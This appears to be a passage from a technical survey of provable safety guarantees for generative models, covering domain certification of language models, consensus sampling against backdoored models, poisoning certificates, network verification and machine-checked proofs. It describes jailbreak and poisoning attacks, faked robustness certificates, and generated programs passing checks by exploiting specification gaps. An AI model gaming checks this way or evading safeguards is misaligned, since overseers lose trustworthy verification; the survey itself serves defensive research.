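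The results were much weaker on medical and biological questions from MMLU, a general exam-style benchmark. The score was 37.1% when the threshold gave a bound of 1, which any model satisfies, and 14.1% with a bound of 10⁻¹⁰. The guide was trained on PubMedQA, and many of the exam questions were unlike its training data even though they were on-topic. Emde and colleagues expect training the guide on similar questions to help.

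Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, also attribute the guide's poor generalisation to its limited training, and start from a pretrained model instead. The theorem holds for any guide, so it still applies. However, a model pretrained on broad text may give forbidden answers a higher G(y), which loosens their bounds.

### Adding up the forbidden answers

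Each atomic certificate covers one exact wording, but an attacker who wants a plan for tax fraud will accept any wording that works. An answer with 40 places where either of two synonyms fits has about a trillion versions. If each version were certified to have a probability of at most 10⁻¹⁰, the resulting bound on their total probability would be about 100. Since a probability can never exceed 1, this bound would not limit the total at all.

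The proof does yield a total if we add up the inequality over all forbidden answers of N tokens:

probability of any such answer ≤ T·2^(kN)·G(F_N)

Here G(F_N) is the probability that the guide, writing freely, produces a forbidden answer of that length. In the medical tests, the threshold that best separated on-topic from off-topic answers was k = 5.35. It multiplies the guide's probability by about 41 per token, or by about 10³² for a 20-token answer. So the total bound is informative only if the guide writes forbidden 20-token answers less than once in 10³² attempts, a rate too low to confirm by sampling.

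A fixed cap C on the ratio would give a simpler total bound of T·C·G(F), where F is the whole forbidden set. But C can't be small if the service is to be useful. Suppose users ask a million different questions, each with its own answer. The guide scores answers without the question as input, so it can give these answers an average probability of at most one in a million. L takes the question as input and gives the right answer a probability near 1. The cap must then be about a million to let typical answers through. For a total bound of 0.1% with one round, the guide itself must produce forbidden answers at most once in a billion attempts.

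The reported domain certificates also cover only a test set. Emde and colleagues state that their certificate of 10⁻¹⁰ applies to a finite set of off-topic responses. Anyone can compute the bound for another response, but it may be higher than the largest bound in that set.

The medical tests focused on answers of at least ten tokens because shorter ones were often ambiguous. Short answers tend to have the loosest bounds, since G(y) is a product of fewer factors. A forbidden answer consisting of a single name or number could therefore be much more likely than the reported bounds suggest.

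VALID's bound grows only linearly with the number of rounds it allows, so allowing ten rounds instead of one makes the bound ten times looser. Five rounds roughly halved the rate of wrongly rejected answers over a wide range of thresholds. Retries by users add up in the same way, and the algorithm does not limit them.

Without a certificate, a model's rare harmful outputs can become likely when requests are repeated many times. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a test of Llama 3.1 8B on 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks (wording designed to defeat the model's safety training). When the model answered each request once, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. With 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

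### Answers that are wrong or out of context

The guide can accept an answer that is permitted in general but wrong for the question. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that answers "Once a year", which is sensible if the user asked about tax reports but terrible advice if the user asked how often to shower. To address this, they train L to repeat the subject of the question in its answer, so that the guide can reject the answer based on the word "shower". This helps only if L still repeats the subject when an attacker writes the prompt.

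The guide is also too weak to tell a correct answer from a similar sentence with the opposite meaning. If a medical chatbot recommended ten times the right dose, the guide might assign that sentence nearly as high a probability as the correct one. Emde and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that VALID can stop a model from producing text on other topics but probably can't align it. Limiting dangerous medical advice would need a separate check.

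They also consider an attacker who asks L to begin its answer with a string that makes the guide assign a high probability to the text. They reply that the attacker can't observe the guide's scores, only whether an answer passes, and that a guide with no training on bomb-making is extremely unlikely to assign a high probability to coherent instructions. Both replies are plausible reasons to think the attack is difficult, but neither is part of the proof. The theorem still holds under this attack because its bound already includes G(y), and the attacker is only aiming for harmful answers whose bounds are loose.

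### Bounding the total for one prompt

Consensus sampling does bound the total probability of all forbidden answers. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) replaces the guide with m models that all receive the prompt. The designer trusts that at least s of them are safe, but doesn't know which.

1. Pick one of the m models at random and draw an answer y from it.
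2. Compute the probability that each model gives to y. Accept y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest values divided by the average of all m values.
3. After R rejected answers, abstain.

One round returns y with probability equal to the average of the s smallest probabilities that the models assign to y. This is at most the average over any fixed group of s models, including the s safest. Summing over all forbidden answers shows that the violation rate of one round is at most the average violation rate of the s safest models. With R rounds, it is at most R times that average. The argument works for every forbidden set, so nobody has to define one.

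Suppose three of five models each break the limit once in a million answers to a given prompt, and the other two are malicious. With s = 3 and R = 20, the system's violation rate is at most 20 in a million.

The bound still depends on the prompt because it uses the models' violation rates on that prompt. Kalai and colleagues note that some jailbreaks work on many models at once, and the guarantee becomes weak or empty against these. They expect the method to work better against backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on. In the example, an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in at least three of the five models.

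The models must also agree often enough to produce answers. If each round accepts its candidate 10% of the time, the system abstains on 12% of requests after 20 rounds, and if each round accepts 1% of the time, it abstains on 82%. Kalai and colleagues call low overlap between language models a crucial limitation. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the method by recording acceptance probabilities after failed rounds and excluding models that seem unsafe for the task.

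Sampling can also bound the total probability of forbidden answers for a single model and a fixed prompt. If 10,000 independent answers contain no violation, the true rate is below about 0.05% with 99% confidence. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that ordinary sampling usually gives a lower bound of zero because harmful answers are so rare. Its method steers generation towards harmful answers to obtain a tighter but still rigorous lower bound. This can prove that a model is at least somewhat unsafe on a prompt, which an operator would want to know before release.

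Some published safety bounds don't cover every possible prompt. *Lumos* (2025) bounds the probability of a safe response using 50 randomly sampled jailbreaks for each prompt. For Llama 3.2 3B, the lower bound averaged 39% and the upper bound 90%. For one prompt, the interval ran from 0% to 56%. A cleverer jailbreak than the kinds sampled could make a safe response less likely than these bounds indicate. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) states that its certificate for a filter against attacks does not cover adversaries who adapt to the filter.

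### Small changes to a prompt

Many certificates cover only inputs close to a known prompt, an approach called certified robustness. Emde and colleagues cite work by Kumar and colleagues that defends against changes to a few tokens. If a filter recognises a harmful request, such a certificate can guarantee that the filter will still recognise it after a few tokens are changed. It gives no protection if the attacker rewrites the request from scratch, whereas VALID's bound still holds.

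### Poisoned training data

VALID's guarantee is vulnerable to tampering with the guide's training data. If an attacker adds tax-fraud advice to that data, G(y) rises for similar answers, and so do their bounds. Protecting against this kind of tampering, called poisoning, requires separate certificates.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) certifies how many training examples an attacker must change to affect an output. It distinguishes stability, where the output doesn't change at all, from validity, where the attacker can't cause a particular harmful output. If poisoning changes the first word of cleaning advice from "You" to "To", the output isn't stable, but the change is harmless. A recommendation to mix bleach with ammonia would violate validity.

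The method splits the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part, and has the models vote on every token. Each example belongs to only one part, so changing one example can change at most one vote. The proof holds even if a poisoned model votes for an arbitrary token.

Suppose 20 models vote on the next token, with 10 votes for A, 9 for B, 1 for C and none for a harmful token H. Switching one vote from A to B changes the result, so the output is barely stable. Making H win takes at least seven switched votes. Switching four from A and three from B leaves A and B with 6 votes each and gives H 7. The attacker therefore has to poison at least seven training examples. The Targeted Partition Aggregation algorithm computes a lower bound on this number for any vote count and target.

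For longer outputs, the models vote on one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. To rule out a harmful phrase, the program computes the number of changes needed to produce each token in the phrase, assuming that the earlier ones have already appeared. Voting on whole phrases is faster, but if the models produce slightly different wordings, the votes are split and the guarantee weakens.

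Ghitu and Wicker tested the method on software agents choosing among 150 tools. They split 50,000 training examples among 500 small models. For the median test case, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, about 0.5% of the data, to make the system call a different valid tool. The system chose the right tool in 67% of cases, compared with 40% for the same base model without this training.

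Running the 500 models one after another on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for the base model. Training only the last three layers of each model made the system about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate fell to 163 examples. With enough hardware, the models can run in parallel, which avoids the delay.

The researchers also poisoned 10% of a dataset of human preferences and compared a single model with a group of 20. In the worst case for the single model, the attack succeeded 48.9% of the time, compared with 5.7% for the group. This test result is encouraging, but it isn't a guarantee, because 20 votes can certify resistance to only about ten changed examples.

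The certificates cover only the data used for fine-tuning. All the voting models start from the same pretrained model, so poisoned pretraining data could affect every vote. Ghitu and Wicker also state that their guarantee doesn't cover attacks through the prompt. The guarantee wouldn't directly repair VALID's bound either, because it certifies which token wins a vote, while VALID requires a limit on the probability that the guide assigns to a whole answer.

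## Proving properties of the network and of its outputs

VALID limits forbidden answers by comparing the probabilities that two networks assign to them, without analysing how either network computes those probabilities. A proof that uses the network's weights can go further and show that every input in a stated region leads to an output within the limit, so outputs for those inputs need no check when the system runs. The alternative is to prove each output correct before anyone uses it, without analysing the generator.

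Analysing the generator works only for small networks or small input regions. Proving that an output is correct works with a generator of any size, but requires an exact definition of "correct".

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) define two properties of verification methods in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*. A method is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it can certify every true one. A guarantee requires soundness. A method that is sound but incomplete may return "unknown" for a safe network.

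### Bounding a two-neuron network

The main techniques can be tried by hand on a network with one input and two neurons:

y = relu(x + 1) − relu(x)

Here relu(u) equals u if u is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose x can be anywhere between −1 and 1, and y must be at most 1.5. If x is negative, the second term is 0 and y is x + 1. If x is positive, the two terms differ by 1. The true range of y is therefore 0 to 1, so the limit holds. An engineer might add these two neurons to a larger network on purpose to cap the value x + 1 at 1, but a verifier has to derive that cap from the weights.

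Interval bound propagation passes ranges through the network one layer at a time. On this region, relu(x + 1) lies between 0 and 2, and relu(x) lies between 0 and 1. The difference therefore lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. This range is sound because it contains the true one, but it is too wide to prove that y is at most 1.5. It is too wide because the method treats the two terms as unrelated. The difference could equal 2 only if x were 1 in the first term and at most 0 in the second.

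Linear relaxation keeps track of x by enclosing each relu between two straight lines. On this region relu(x + 1) is simply x + 1. The other term, relu(x), lies below (x + 1)/2 and above αx for any slope α between 0 and 1. This gives

(x + 1)/2 ≤ y ≤ 1 + (1 − α)·x

The left side is at least 0, and the right side is at most 2 − α. A slope of 0 gives the same upper bound on y as the intervals, a slope of 0.5 gives 1.5, and a slope of 1 gives the exact maximum. Verifiers can search for good slopes with gradient steps. Every slope in the permitted range gives a sound bound, so a poor search can only make the bound looser.

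Branch-and-bound divides the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. If the verifier splits the region at x = 0, relu(x) is 0 on the left and x on the right. Both cases are linear, and the bounds give the true range of y.

Intervals can also prove the limit after enough splits. For a piece [a, b] to the right of 0, the interval upper bound is 1 + (b − a), so splitting again at 0.5 proves that y is at most 1.5. Proving that y is at most 1.01 would take 100 pieces to the right of 0. A network with ten inputs that each needed 100 pieces would need 10²⁰ pieces in total. Splitting on whether each neuron is active avoids this growth, but n undecided neurons can still produce 2ⁿ cases. The search is feasible only if the bounds settle most cases early.

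### Letting a solver search for the worst input

Mixed-integer programming hands the whole search to a general-purpose solver, which accepts linear constraints and variables restricted to whole numbers. Suppose the input u of a neuron lies between a negative number l and a positive number U. The equation z = relu(u) then becomes four inequalities with a variable b that must be 0 or 1:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ u, z ≤ U·b, z ≤ u − l·(1 − b)

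If b is 0, z must be 0 and u can't be positive. If b is 1, z must equal u and u can't be negative. The engineer adds the network's other equations and the input region, then uses the solver to maximise the violation, as an attacker who knows every weight would try to do. If the solver finishes, it returns the worst input and the exact size of the violation. If it stops early, its best upper bound on the violation is still a valid guarantee, though it may be loose.

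*Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) introduced this approach for electricity grids. Grid operators repeatedly calculate how much each generator should produce to meet demand cheaply without overloading any line. A neural network trained on solved cases can predict these amounts much faster. The network gives one output for each input, like an image generator whose starting noise is fixed.

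The networks had three hidden layers of 50 neurons. Each load could vary between 60% and 100% of its maximum. The table compares the largest violations among 100,000 sampled cases with those the solver found. Violations are in megawatts, averaged over five networks per grid. A bus is a point where lines, generators or loads connect.

| Grid | Generator limits, samples | Generator limits, solver | Line limits, samples | Line limits, solver |
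|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 buses | 51.9 | 270.6 | 37.2 | 120.0 |
| 57 buses | 4.2 | 23.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 118 buses | 149.4 | 997.8 | 15.6 | 510.8 |
| 300 buses | 474.5 | 3,658.5 | 692.7 | 3,449.3 |

Across the seven grids in the study, the solver's worst cases were on average 6.7 times as large as the worst in the samples, and up to 32.7 times as large. Solving took an average of 1.4 minutes on a laptop, after 3.4 minutes spent tightening the bounds on each neuron.

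The worst inputs lay at the edges of the permitted range. When Venzke and colleagues narrowed the range to between 68% and 92% of maximum load on three of the grids, every worst case fell below 20% of its original size. An engineer can therefore reduce the worst case by training a network on a wider range of inputs than it will receive in use.

To reduce the number of cases, the researchers fixed every neuron that was active in all the samples or inactive in all of them, on average 56.5% of the neurons. This weakens the proof, because a neuron that didn't switch in the samples might switch elsewhere in the region, and fixing it excludes the inputs for which it would. The violations in the table are still real because actual inputs cause them, so the comparison with sampling holds. The claim that no input does worse, including the zero violation for lines in the 57-bus grid, also needs a proof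 that the fixed neurons can't switch.

### Larger grids and looser bounds

That study used a linear approximation of power flow. The full equations multiply voltages by currents, which makes the problem much harder to solve. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis (2022), in *Global Performance Guarantees for Neural Network Models of AC Power Flow*, cite an earlier attempt on a 39-bus grid in which the solver could not determine the worst line overload within five hours.

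In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) applied linear relaxation and branch-and-bound to the full equations on grids of up to 793 buses. Their networks had three hidden layers of 75 to 250 neurons. The verifier can only test whether the violation stays below a given threshold, so the researchers found each bound by binary search.

1. Start with a lower and an upper limit on the worst violation, and test the threshold halfway between them.
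2. If the verifier proves the threshold, make it the new upper limit.
3. If the verifier finds a counterexample or runs out of time, raise the lower limit.
4. Repeat until the limits are close together or the total time is used up, then return the upper limit.

If a test in step 3 times out, the resulting bound is looser but still valid. If every test times out, the result is the initial upper limit, so that limit must also be a proven bound.

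The researchers also trained a second version of each network with the proven bounds added to the training objective. The table shows how far any voltage exceeded its limits, as a multiple of the grid's nominal voltage. The test set had 5,000 cases.

| Grid | Ordinary training, worst in test | Ordinary training, proven bound | Bound-based training, worst in test | Bound-based training, proven bound |
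|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 buses | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 118 buses | 0.03 | 1.32 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| 300 buses | 0.13 | 2.73 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 793 buses | 0.01 | 53.0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The true worst case lies between the test result and the proven bound. For the largest grid, it is between 0.01 and 53.0 after ordinary training and between 0.05 and 0.35 after bound-based training. Bound-based training made the network easier to verify, but these figures don't show whether it made the worst voltage better or worse. Giraud and colleagues acknowledge that the bound of 0.35 may need to come down before operators could widely use such a network.

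For line flows on the 57-bus grid, bound-based training lowered the proven bound from 10.96 to 0, so no demand in the region leads to a predicted overload. This guarantee covers only predicted flows, which the verifier calculates from the network's output, the voltage at every bus. Those voltages need not deliver exactly the power that each customer draws. The match for individual loads averaged 98.4% on the 57-bus grid and 84.9% on the 793-bus grid. The real grid has to supply the actual demand, so its line flows can differ from the verified ones.

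The researchers also tested networks that propose only generator settings and leave the rest to a conventional power-flow solver. The results match demand exactly, but the verifier can't bound the line flows because the solver computes them iteratively rather than with a fixed formula.

The bound-based objective penalised the average bound over all generators, so optimisation could lower the average while leaving individual bounds large. On the 118-bus grid, more than 70% of the bounds fell below 0.5% of the generator's capacity, but one remained at 10.83%.

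### How large a network can be

Researchers compare verifiers at the annual VNN-COMP competition. Each problem consists of a network, an input region, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 150, and "unknown" scores zero, which discourages guessing. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13 tools. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which had also won in 2025. It combines linear relaxation with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor and accepts many kinds of network, including transformers, the design behind most language models. The organisers still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

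A network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists a benchmark named after VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights in its standard form. Tools can attempt such networks when the input region is a small neighbourhood of one image, because most neurons then stay active or inactive throughout the region. The power-grid networks have at most 750 hidden neurons, but their input region is a grid's whole operating range, over which many more neurons can be either active or inactive.

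For very large networks, one of the 2025 tools, NNV, also offers a statistical method that scales better but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

Current methods can prove properties of small generative models. The 2025 verification benchmarks included cgan, a conditional generative adversarial network, which is a type of image generator that produces its output in a single pass. *Support Is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (Xu, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) trains variational autoencoders with proven bounds. In these models, an encoder turns the input into a probability distribution over short codes, and a decoder turns a code drawn at random from that distribution into the output.

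1. Find a box of codes that contains at least a share 1 − δ of the probability, whichever input in the region the encoder receives.
2. Use intervals to bound the decoder's worst error over that box.

The error then stays below the bound with probability at least 1 − δ for every input in the region. For example, suppose the code is a single number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean between −0.1 and 0.1. A box from −1.97 to 1.97 contains at least 95% of the probability, whatever the mean.

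The remaining 5% of outputs have no bound. Someone who draws ten outputs and keeps the one with the highest score could therefore keep one whose code lies outside the box up to 40% of the time. A designer can prevent this by redrawing any code that falls outside the box. The bound would then hold for every output, because the decoder adds no randomness of its own.

Nobody appears to have verified a full-sized diffusion model or large language model from input to output in this way. A diffusion model applies its network about 100 times, and the bounds can get looser each time. If each step made the range 10% too wide and these errors multiplied, the final range would be nearly 14,000 times too wide. A language model has discrete inputs, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different 20-token prompts. Each token it generates also becomes part of the next input.

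*Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* treats the planner as too large to analyse directly. It instead adds a small neural controller that steers the robot along the planned path, and bounds where the robot can go under that controller.

A proof about a network applies to only one fixed set of weights, so every round of fine-tuning requires a new proof. In principle, a proof could cover all the weights that training might produce. Sosnin and colleagues encode all of training as one mixed-integer problem, in which an attacker may change a limited number of training examples. The method gives the exact worst case for small linear models, but only for one random seed and one fixed order of the data.

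### Proving the output instead

When the output is a program, a machine can prove it correct. In a language such as Dafny, the programmer gives each function a specification, made up of preconditions that its inputs must meet and postconditions that its result must meet. The verifier translates the code and the specification into logical formulas, then tries to prove that every input meeting the preconditions gives a result meeting the postconditions. A language model can write the code and any hints the proof needs. If the proof fails, the system rejects the program.

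This is the generate-and-check design described earlier, which works regardless of the generator's size. A successful proof covers every future run of the program, whereas the check on a robot's path covers only that path.

The check is exact, but only for the specification as written. Suppose a language model has to write a path planner for the room with the pillar, but the postcondition requires only the waypoints, not the lines between them, to avoid the pillar. The verifier would then correctly accept a planner whose paths run through the pillar.

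A planner that always returns an empty path would satisfy a postcondition that covers the whole path. It would be useless, but it wouldn't break the limit. For a hard constraint, the dangerous mistake is a specification that permits something the limit forbids. Also requiring the path to run from the start to the goal would rule out the empty-path planner.

A specification can also be vacuous, meaning that it holds for reasons unrelated to the program. Any code satisfies a specification if no input can meet its preconditions or if the assumptions contradict each other. The Dafny code in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) specifies the square root of x as a number r ≥ 0 with r·r = x, but only for non-negative x. Without that condition, the verifier would accept that some real number has a square of −1. Any statement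 follows from a contradiction, so a generated proof could use this one to prove anything.

Optimisation makes gaps in the specification matter more, even though the verifier makes no mistakes. Suppose that one candidate program in 10,000 solves a difficult task properly and one in 1,000 passes by exploiting a gap. A system that generates programs until one passes will return an exploit about 91% of the time. Training the model on the verifier's results would favour exploits further, because they are the easier way to earn the reward.

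The people responsible for the limit should write the specification themselves, and the generator should not be able to edit it or add assumptions. They can also test the specification on a few programs they know to be wrong. If the verifier accepts one, the specification is too weak. They can check that the preconditions don't contradict each other by finding one example that meets them all.

Even a carefully written specification usually covers only part of what people want. The main specification in Tobler and colleagues' code requires that their program never certify an output wrongly. A program that certifies nothing would also meet it, so they tested theirs on trained image classifiers to see whether it was useful.

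The specification language can also cause errors. Ladner and colleagues report that the competition's original format had no well-defined syntax, so each team wrote its own parser, and the tools differed subtly in what they accepted. A new version introduced in 2026 has a formal grammar.

### When the certifier is wrong

While developing their certifier, Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in an existing one. That program, by Leino and colleagues, certifies that no small change to an image would alter a classifier's answer. It relies on a number L that limits how fast the difference between two classes' scores can change as the image changes. An answer is safe against changes of size ε if, for every other class,

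leading score − other score > ε·L

For example, with a lead of 3 and an L of 1.5, no change smaller than 2 can alter the answer. The certificate is wrong if the program underestimates L.

The first error did that for networks with small weights. Tobler and colleagues trained a digit classifier with no special protection. They then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in the last, which leaves its answers essentially unchanged. The certifier reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were correctly classified and safe against changes of size up to 1.58. They found changes within that size that altered the answer for 8,682 of the images. Someone could publish such a model with a false certificate that anyone could reproduce by running the certifier.

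The second error made the program certify any answer for which all classes had equal scores, however large the permitted change. Such ties rarely happen by chance, but an attacker can use gradient descent to find an image that produces one. The third error came from rounding, which could make the computed L exactly 0 for networks with very small weights. The program then certified every answer in which one class scored highest.

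The method for estimating L was also unsound. It used power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by a matrix to estimate the most the matrix can stretch any vector. The estimate approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes it too small. For instance, if a matrix multiplies one coordinate by 3 and leaves the other unchanged, the true value is 3, but the first estimate from the vector (0.1, 1) is about 1.04. A certifier that used this estimate would permit changes almost three times too large.

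The replacement certifier calculates upper bounds on L once for each network, then checks each answer against them. It uses exact fractions instead of rounded decimals, and Dafny has verified the code for both stages. The researchers cite an estimate that verifying a program takes roughly ten times as much work as writing it. They acknowledge that some rounding issues remain. Users also have to trust Dafny and the specification.

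Rounding causes similar trouble in the competition. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that met the constraints only within a tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to meet the constraints exactly. If its output meets them only to within 0.0001, the tool still earns full points, but the organisers don't count the result as evidence against another tool's proof.

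The tool ACT can catch some of these errors without verifying the code. It runs the network on sampled inputs and checks that every result lies within the bounds it has computed. Any result outside them proves that the bounds are wrong, but the test can miss errors even with thousands of samples.

### What a certificate covers

Even a correct certificate may not protect against real attacks. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, argue that certificates for classifiers may provide more "security theater" than security. A certificate shows that nearby inputs receive the same answer, but not that the answer is correct. If an attacker has already altered an image so that the classifier mislabels it, the wrong answer can be certified too.

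They illustrate this with a classifier that ignores its input and always favours the same class with a probability of 75%. Many certificates come from randomised smoothing, which runs the classifier on many noisy copies of the input and counts the answers. It certifies changes up to a size of

r = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the size of the noise, p₁ is a lower bound on the share of the most common answer, p₂ is an upper bound on the share of the second, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ at 0.5 and two classes, the constant classifier has a certified size of about 0.34 for every input, although it is useless. Smoothing works with almost any network, while bounds computed layer by layer require a lot of computation as networks grow. However, smoothing's certificates hold only with high probability.

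This objection is much weaker for limits on generated outputs. A classifier's certificate compares the answer with the one for the original image, so it matters whether the attacker has already changed that image. A proof that no demand between 60% and 100% of maximum leads to a predicted line overload does not refer to an original input, so it covers genuine and manipulated demands alike. However, a generator that always returns the same feasible output is the counterpart of the constant classifier.

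Cullen and colleagues' other main objection is that the certified region may not match what attackers do. Most certificates limit the total numerical change to the input. In a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1, a change of size 1.58 can turn two pixels from black to white, or change every pixel by about 0.056. Shifting a pattern of one-pixel stripes sideways by a single pixel is a change of size 28, although a person would barely notice it. Rotating an image can also take it outside the certified region.

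A proof that covers only a limited region of inputs is sufficient if the system can recognise inputs outside that region and keep them from the network. A grid operator can compare each load with its permitted range and use a conventional solver whenever one falls outside, so the proof covers every input that reaches the network. An image filter can't make this check because it receives only the possibly altered image and can't measure how far that image is from the original.

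Cullen and colleagues also warn that certificates can guide attackers by showing them where not to search. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. If the system rejects all inputs outside a fully verified region, the certificates are of little use to an attacker.

Engineers can make the region more realistic by describing it with a generative model. Such a model might learn from photographs how fog changes a street scene, with a few numbers controlling the fog's density and colour. A verifier could then prove a property for every setting of those numbers. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) describes learning transformations between image domains from data and includes a chapter on certified robustness against real-world distribution shifts. A proof of this kind covers only the images that the fog model can produce.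 If its training photographs contained no dense fog, the certificate may not cover dense fog, and the verifier cannot detect the omission.

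## When the limit is measured by a learned model or the inputs shift

A certificate for driving in fog depends on a learned model of fog. Many other guarantees also depend on something learned or measured, because the program checks an estimate ĥ(x) of the limit instead of the true h(x). Suppose it returns only outputs with ĥ(x) at least m, and the estimate is never too high by more than e. Then

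h(x) ≥ m − e

so every output is feasible if the margin m is at least e. Here e is the largest error over all the outputs that the system could return. An average error from a test set can be far smaller, and optimisation or an attacker can find the outputs where the error is largest.

How well e can be bounded depends on the source of the estimate, which may be a learned safety score, an image decoder or a sensor. Without a bound on e, statistical methods can still limit the violation rate, but only if the outputs in use resemble the calibration data or differ from them in a known way.

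### "Almost surely" safe, according to a score

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) presents InferenceGuard, a method that searches for good answers from a language model without changing its weights. It treats writing an answer as a constrained decision process, in which the state is the prompt and the tokens so far, and each action adds a token. A task cost measures how unhelpful the finished answer is, and a safety cost penalises harm along the way. The total safety cost must stay within a budget d "almost surely", which means with probability one.

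The usual form of this constraint, as in Safe RLHF, limits only the average total safety cost. InferenceGuard instead adds the remaining budget z to the state. The budget starts at d, and each token reduces it by that token's safety cost, apart from a small adjustment for discounting. Once the budget runs out, the task cost becomes infinite.

Running out of budget carries an infinite cost, so a policy for choosing tokens that does this even once in a billion answers has an infinite average cost. Any policy with a finite average cost therefore stays within the budget with probability one. The theorem assumes that an optimal policy with a finite cost exists. It also requires safety costs that are never negative, because otherwise harmless text late in an answer could restore budget that harmful text had used up. The cost model in the experiments does produce negative values, which must be set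 to zero for the proof to apply.

The theorem describes an ideal policy, which the program approximates by search. A second network, the critic, uses the language model's internal state to predict how helpful the finished answer will be and whether it will stay within the budget.

1. Draw 128 continuations of 32 tokens each.
2. Score each one by its predicted task cost, or by a large penalty if the critic expects it to exceed the budget.
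3. If none passes, draw a second set, avoiding the tokens that failed at each position.
4. Keep the best quarter and repeat until the answers are complete.
5. Return the answer with the best score.

Ji and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and on Beaver-7B-v3, which had been safety-trained. In the table, best-of-200 selection uses an ordinary penalty with a fixed weight.

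| Method | Alpaca, within budget | Alpaca, average cost | Beaver, within budget | Beaver, average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 29.5% | 1.33 | 75.9% | −2.89 |
| Best of 200 with a penalty | 54.2% | −0.72 | 85.8% | −3.62 |
| InferenceGuard without the critic | 88.1% | −0.63 | 99.7% | −2.96 |
| InferenceGuard with the critic | 91.0% | −1.01 | 100% | −2.94 |

On Alpaca, best-of-200 and InferenceGuard without the critic had similar average costs, but InferenceGuard kept many more answers within the budget. This supports tracking the budget within each answer. InferenceGuard with the critic scored higher on helpfulness than ordinary sampling, but it took 71 seconds per answer on Alpaca and 39 on Beaver, while ordinary sampling took about one second.

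The researchers used the same learned cost model to train the critic, guide the search and evaluate the results. The 100% therefore means that no test answer exceeded a total cost of 10 on this model's scale. It doesn't measure how many answers were harmful. An independent judge's ratings can differ sharply from such scores, as GPT-4's did in the Safe RLHF tests described earlier.

Another method in the comparison, ARGS, chooses each token by its score. Guided by the cost model, it kept 98.4% of Beaver's answers within the budget. But its average helpfulness score was close to zero, most of its answers were very short, and the published examples are barely grammatical, so a low cost score can come from useless text.

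Separately, only 91% of answers on Alpaca met the budget, even by the score that guided the search, because the program returns its best candidate even when none passes. If it returned a fixed refusal instead, every answer would meet the budget by the generate-and-check argument, without needing an optimal policy. This stronger guarantee would still apply only to the score.

Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work. Their cost model reads both the prompt and the answer, so an attacker can try to lower the cost it assigns to a harmful answer by changing the prompt. VALID's guide model avoids this weakness because it never receives the prompt.

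### Searching for a score's mistakes

In offline design, an engineer trains a model on a fixed set of measurements and uses it to choose new designs before measuring any of them. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) studies this for proteins, where the model predicts a property such as brightness from the sequence. The researchers warn that the search can lead to designs whose predicted properties are attractive but untrustworthy.

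This can happen even if the model's errors average zero. Suppose the true quality of the candidates has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the prediction errors have the same spread. The engineer picks the candidate with the highest prediction out of 1,000. Its prediction is about 4.6 on average, but its true quality is only about 2.3, because picking the highest prediction tends to select a candidate with a large positive error.

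Suppose the limit requires a quality of at least 3, and the selected candidate's predicted quality is 4.6, a margin of 1.6. The candidate breaks the limit more than 80% of the time, even though the prediction for a randomly chosen candidate is too high by that much only about 6% of the time.

Conservative scoring lowers each prediction to allow for its likely error. In the example, half of the variation in the predictions is error, so the best estimate of the true quality is half the prediction. To be 99% sure of a quality of at least 3, the engineer would need a prediction of about 9.3, which practically none of the 1,000 candidates reach. Conservative scoring therefore prevents a false claim, but the engineer needs a more accurate model to find a usable design. With errors a tenth as large, a prediction of about 3.3 is enough, and slightly under half of such searches find a candidate that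 reaches it.

In practice, engineers don't know the spread of the errors and have to estimate it. They commonly use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a variance with every prediction. They can also use an ensemble of neural networks and treat disagreement between the networks as a sign of uncertainty. Fannjiang and colleagues note that engineers have used Gaussian process variances to design enzymes that tolerate more heat and to select compounds that bind more strongly to a target. They add that it is unclear how to obtain practically meaningful guarantees for these variances, and that ensembles have no formal guarantee. Networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake, in which case their disagreement understates the uncertainty.

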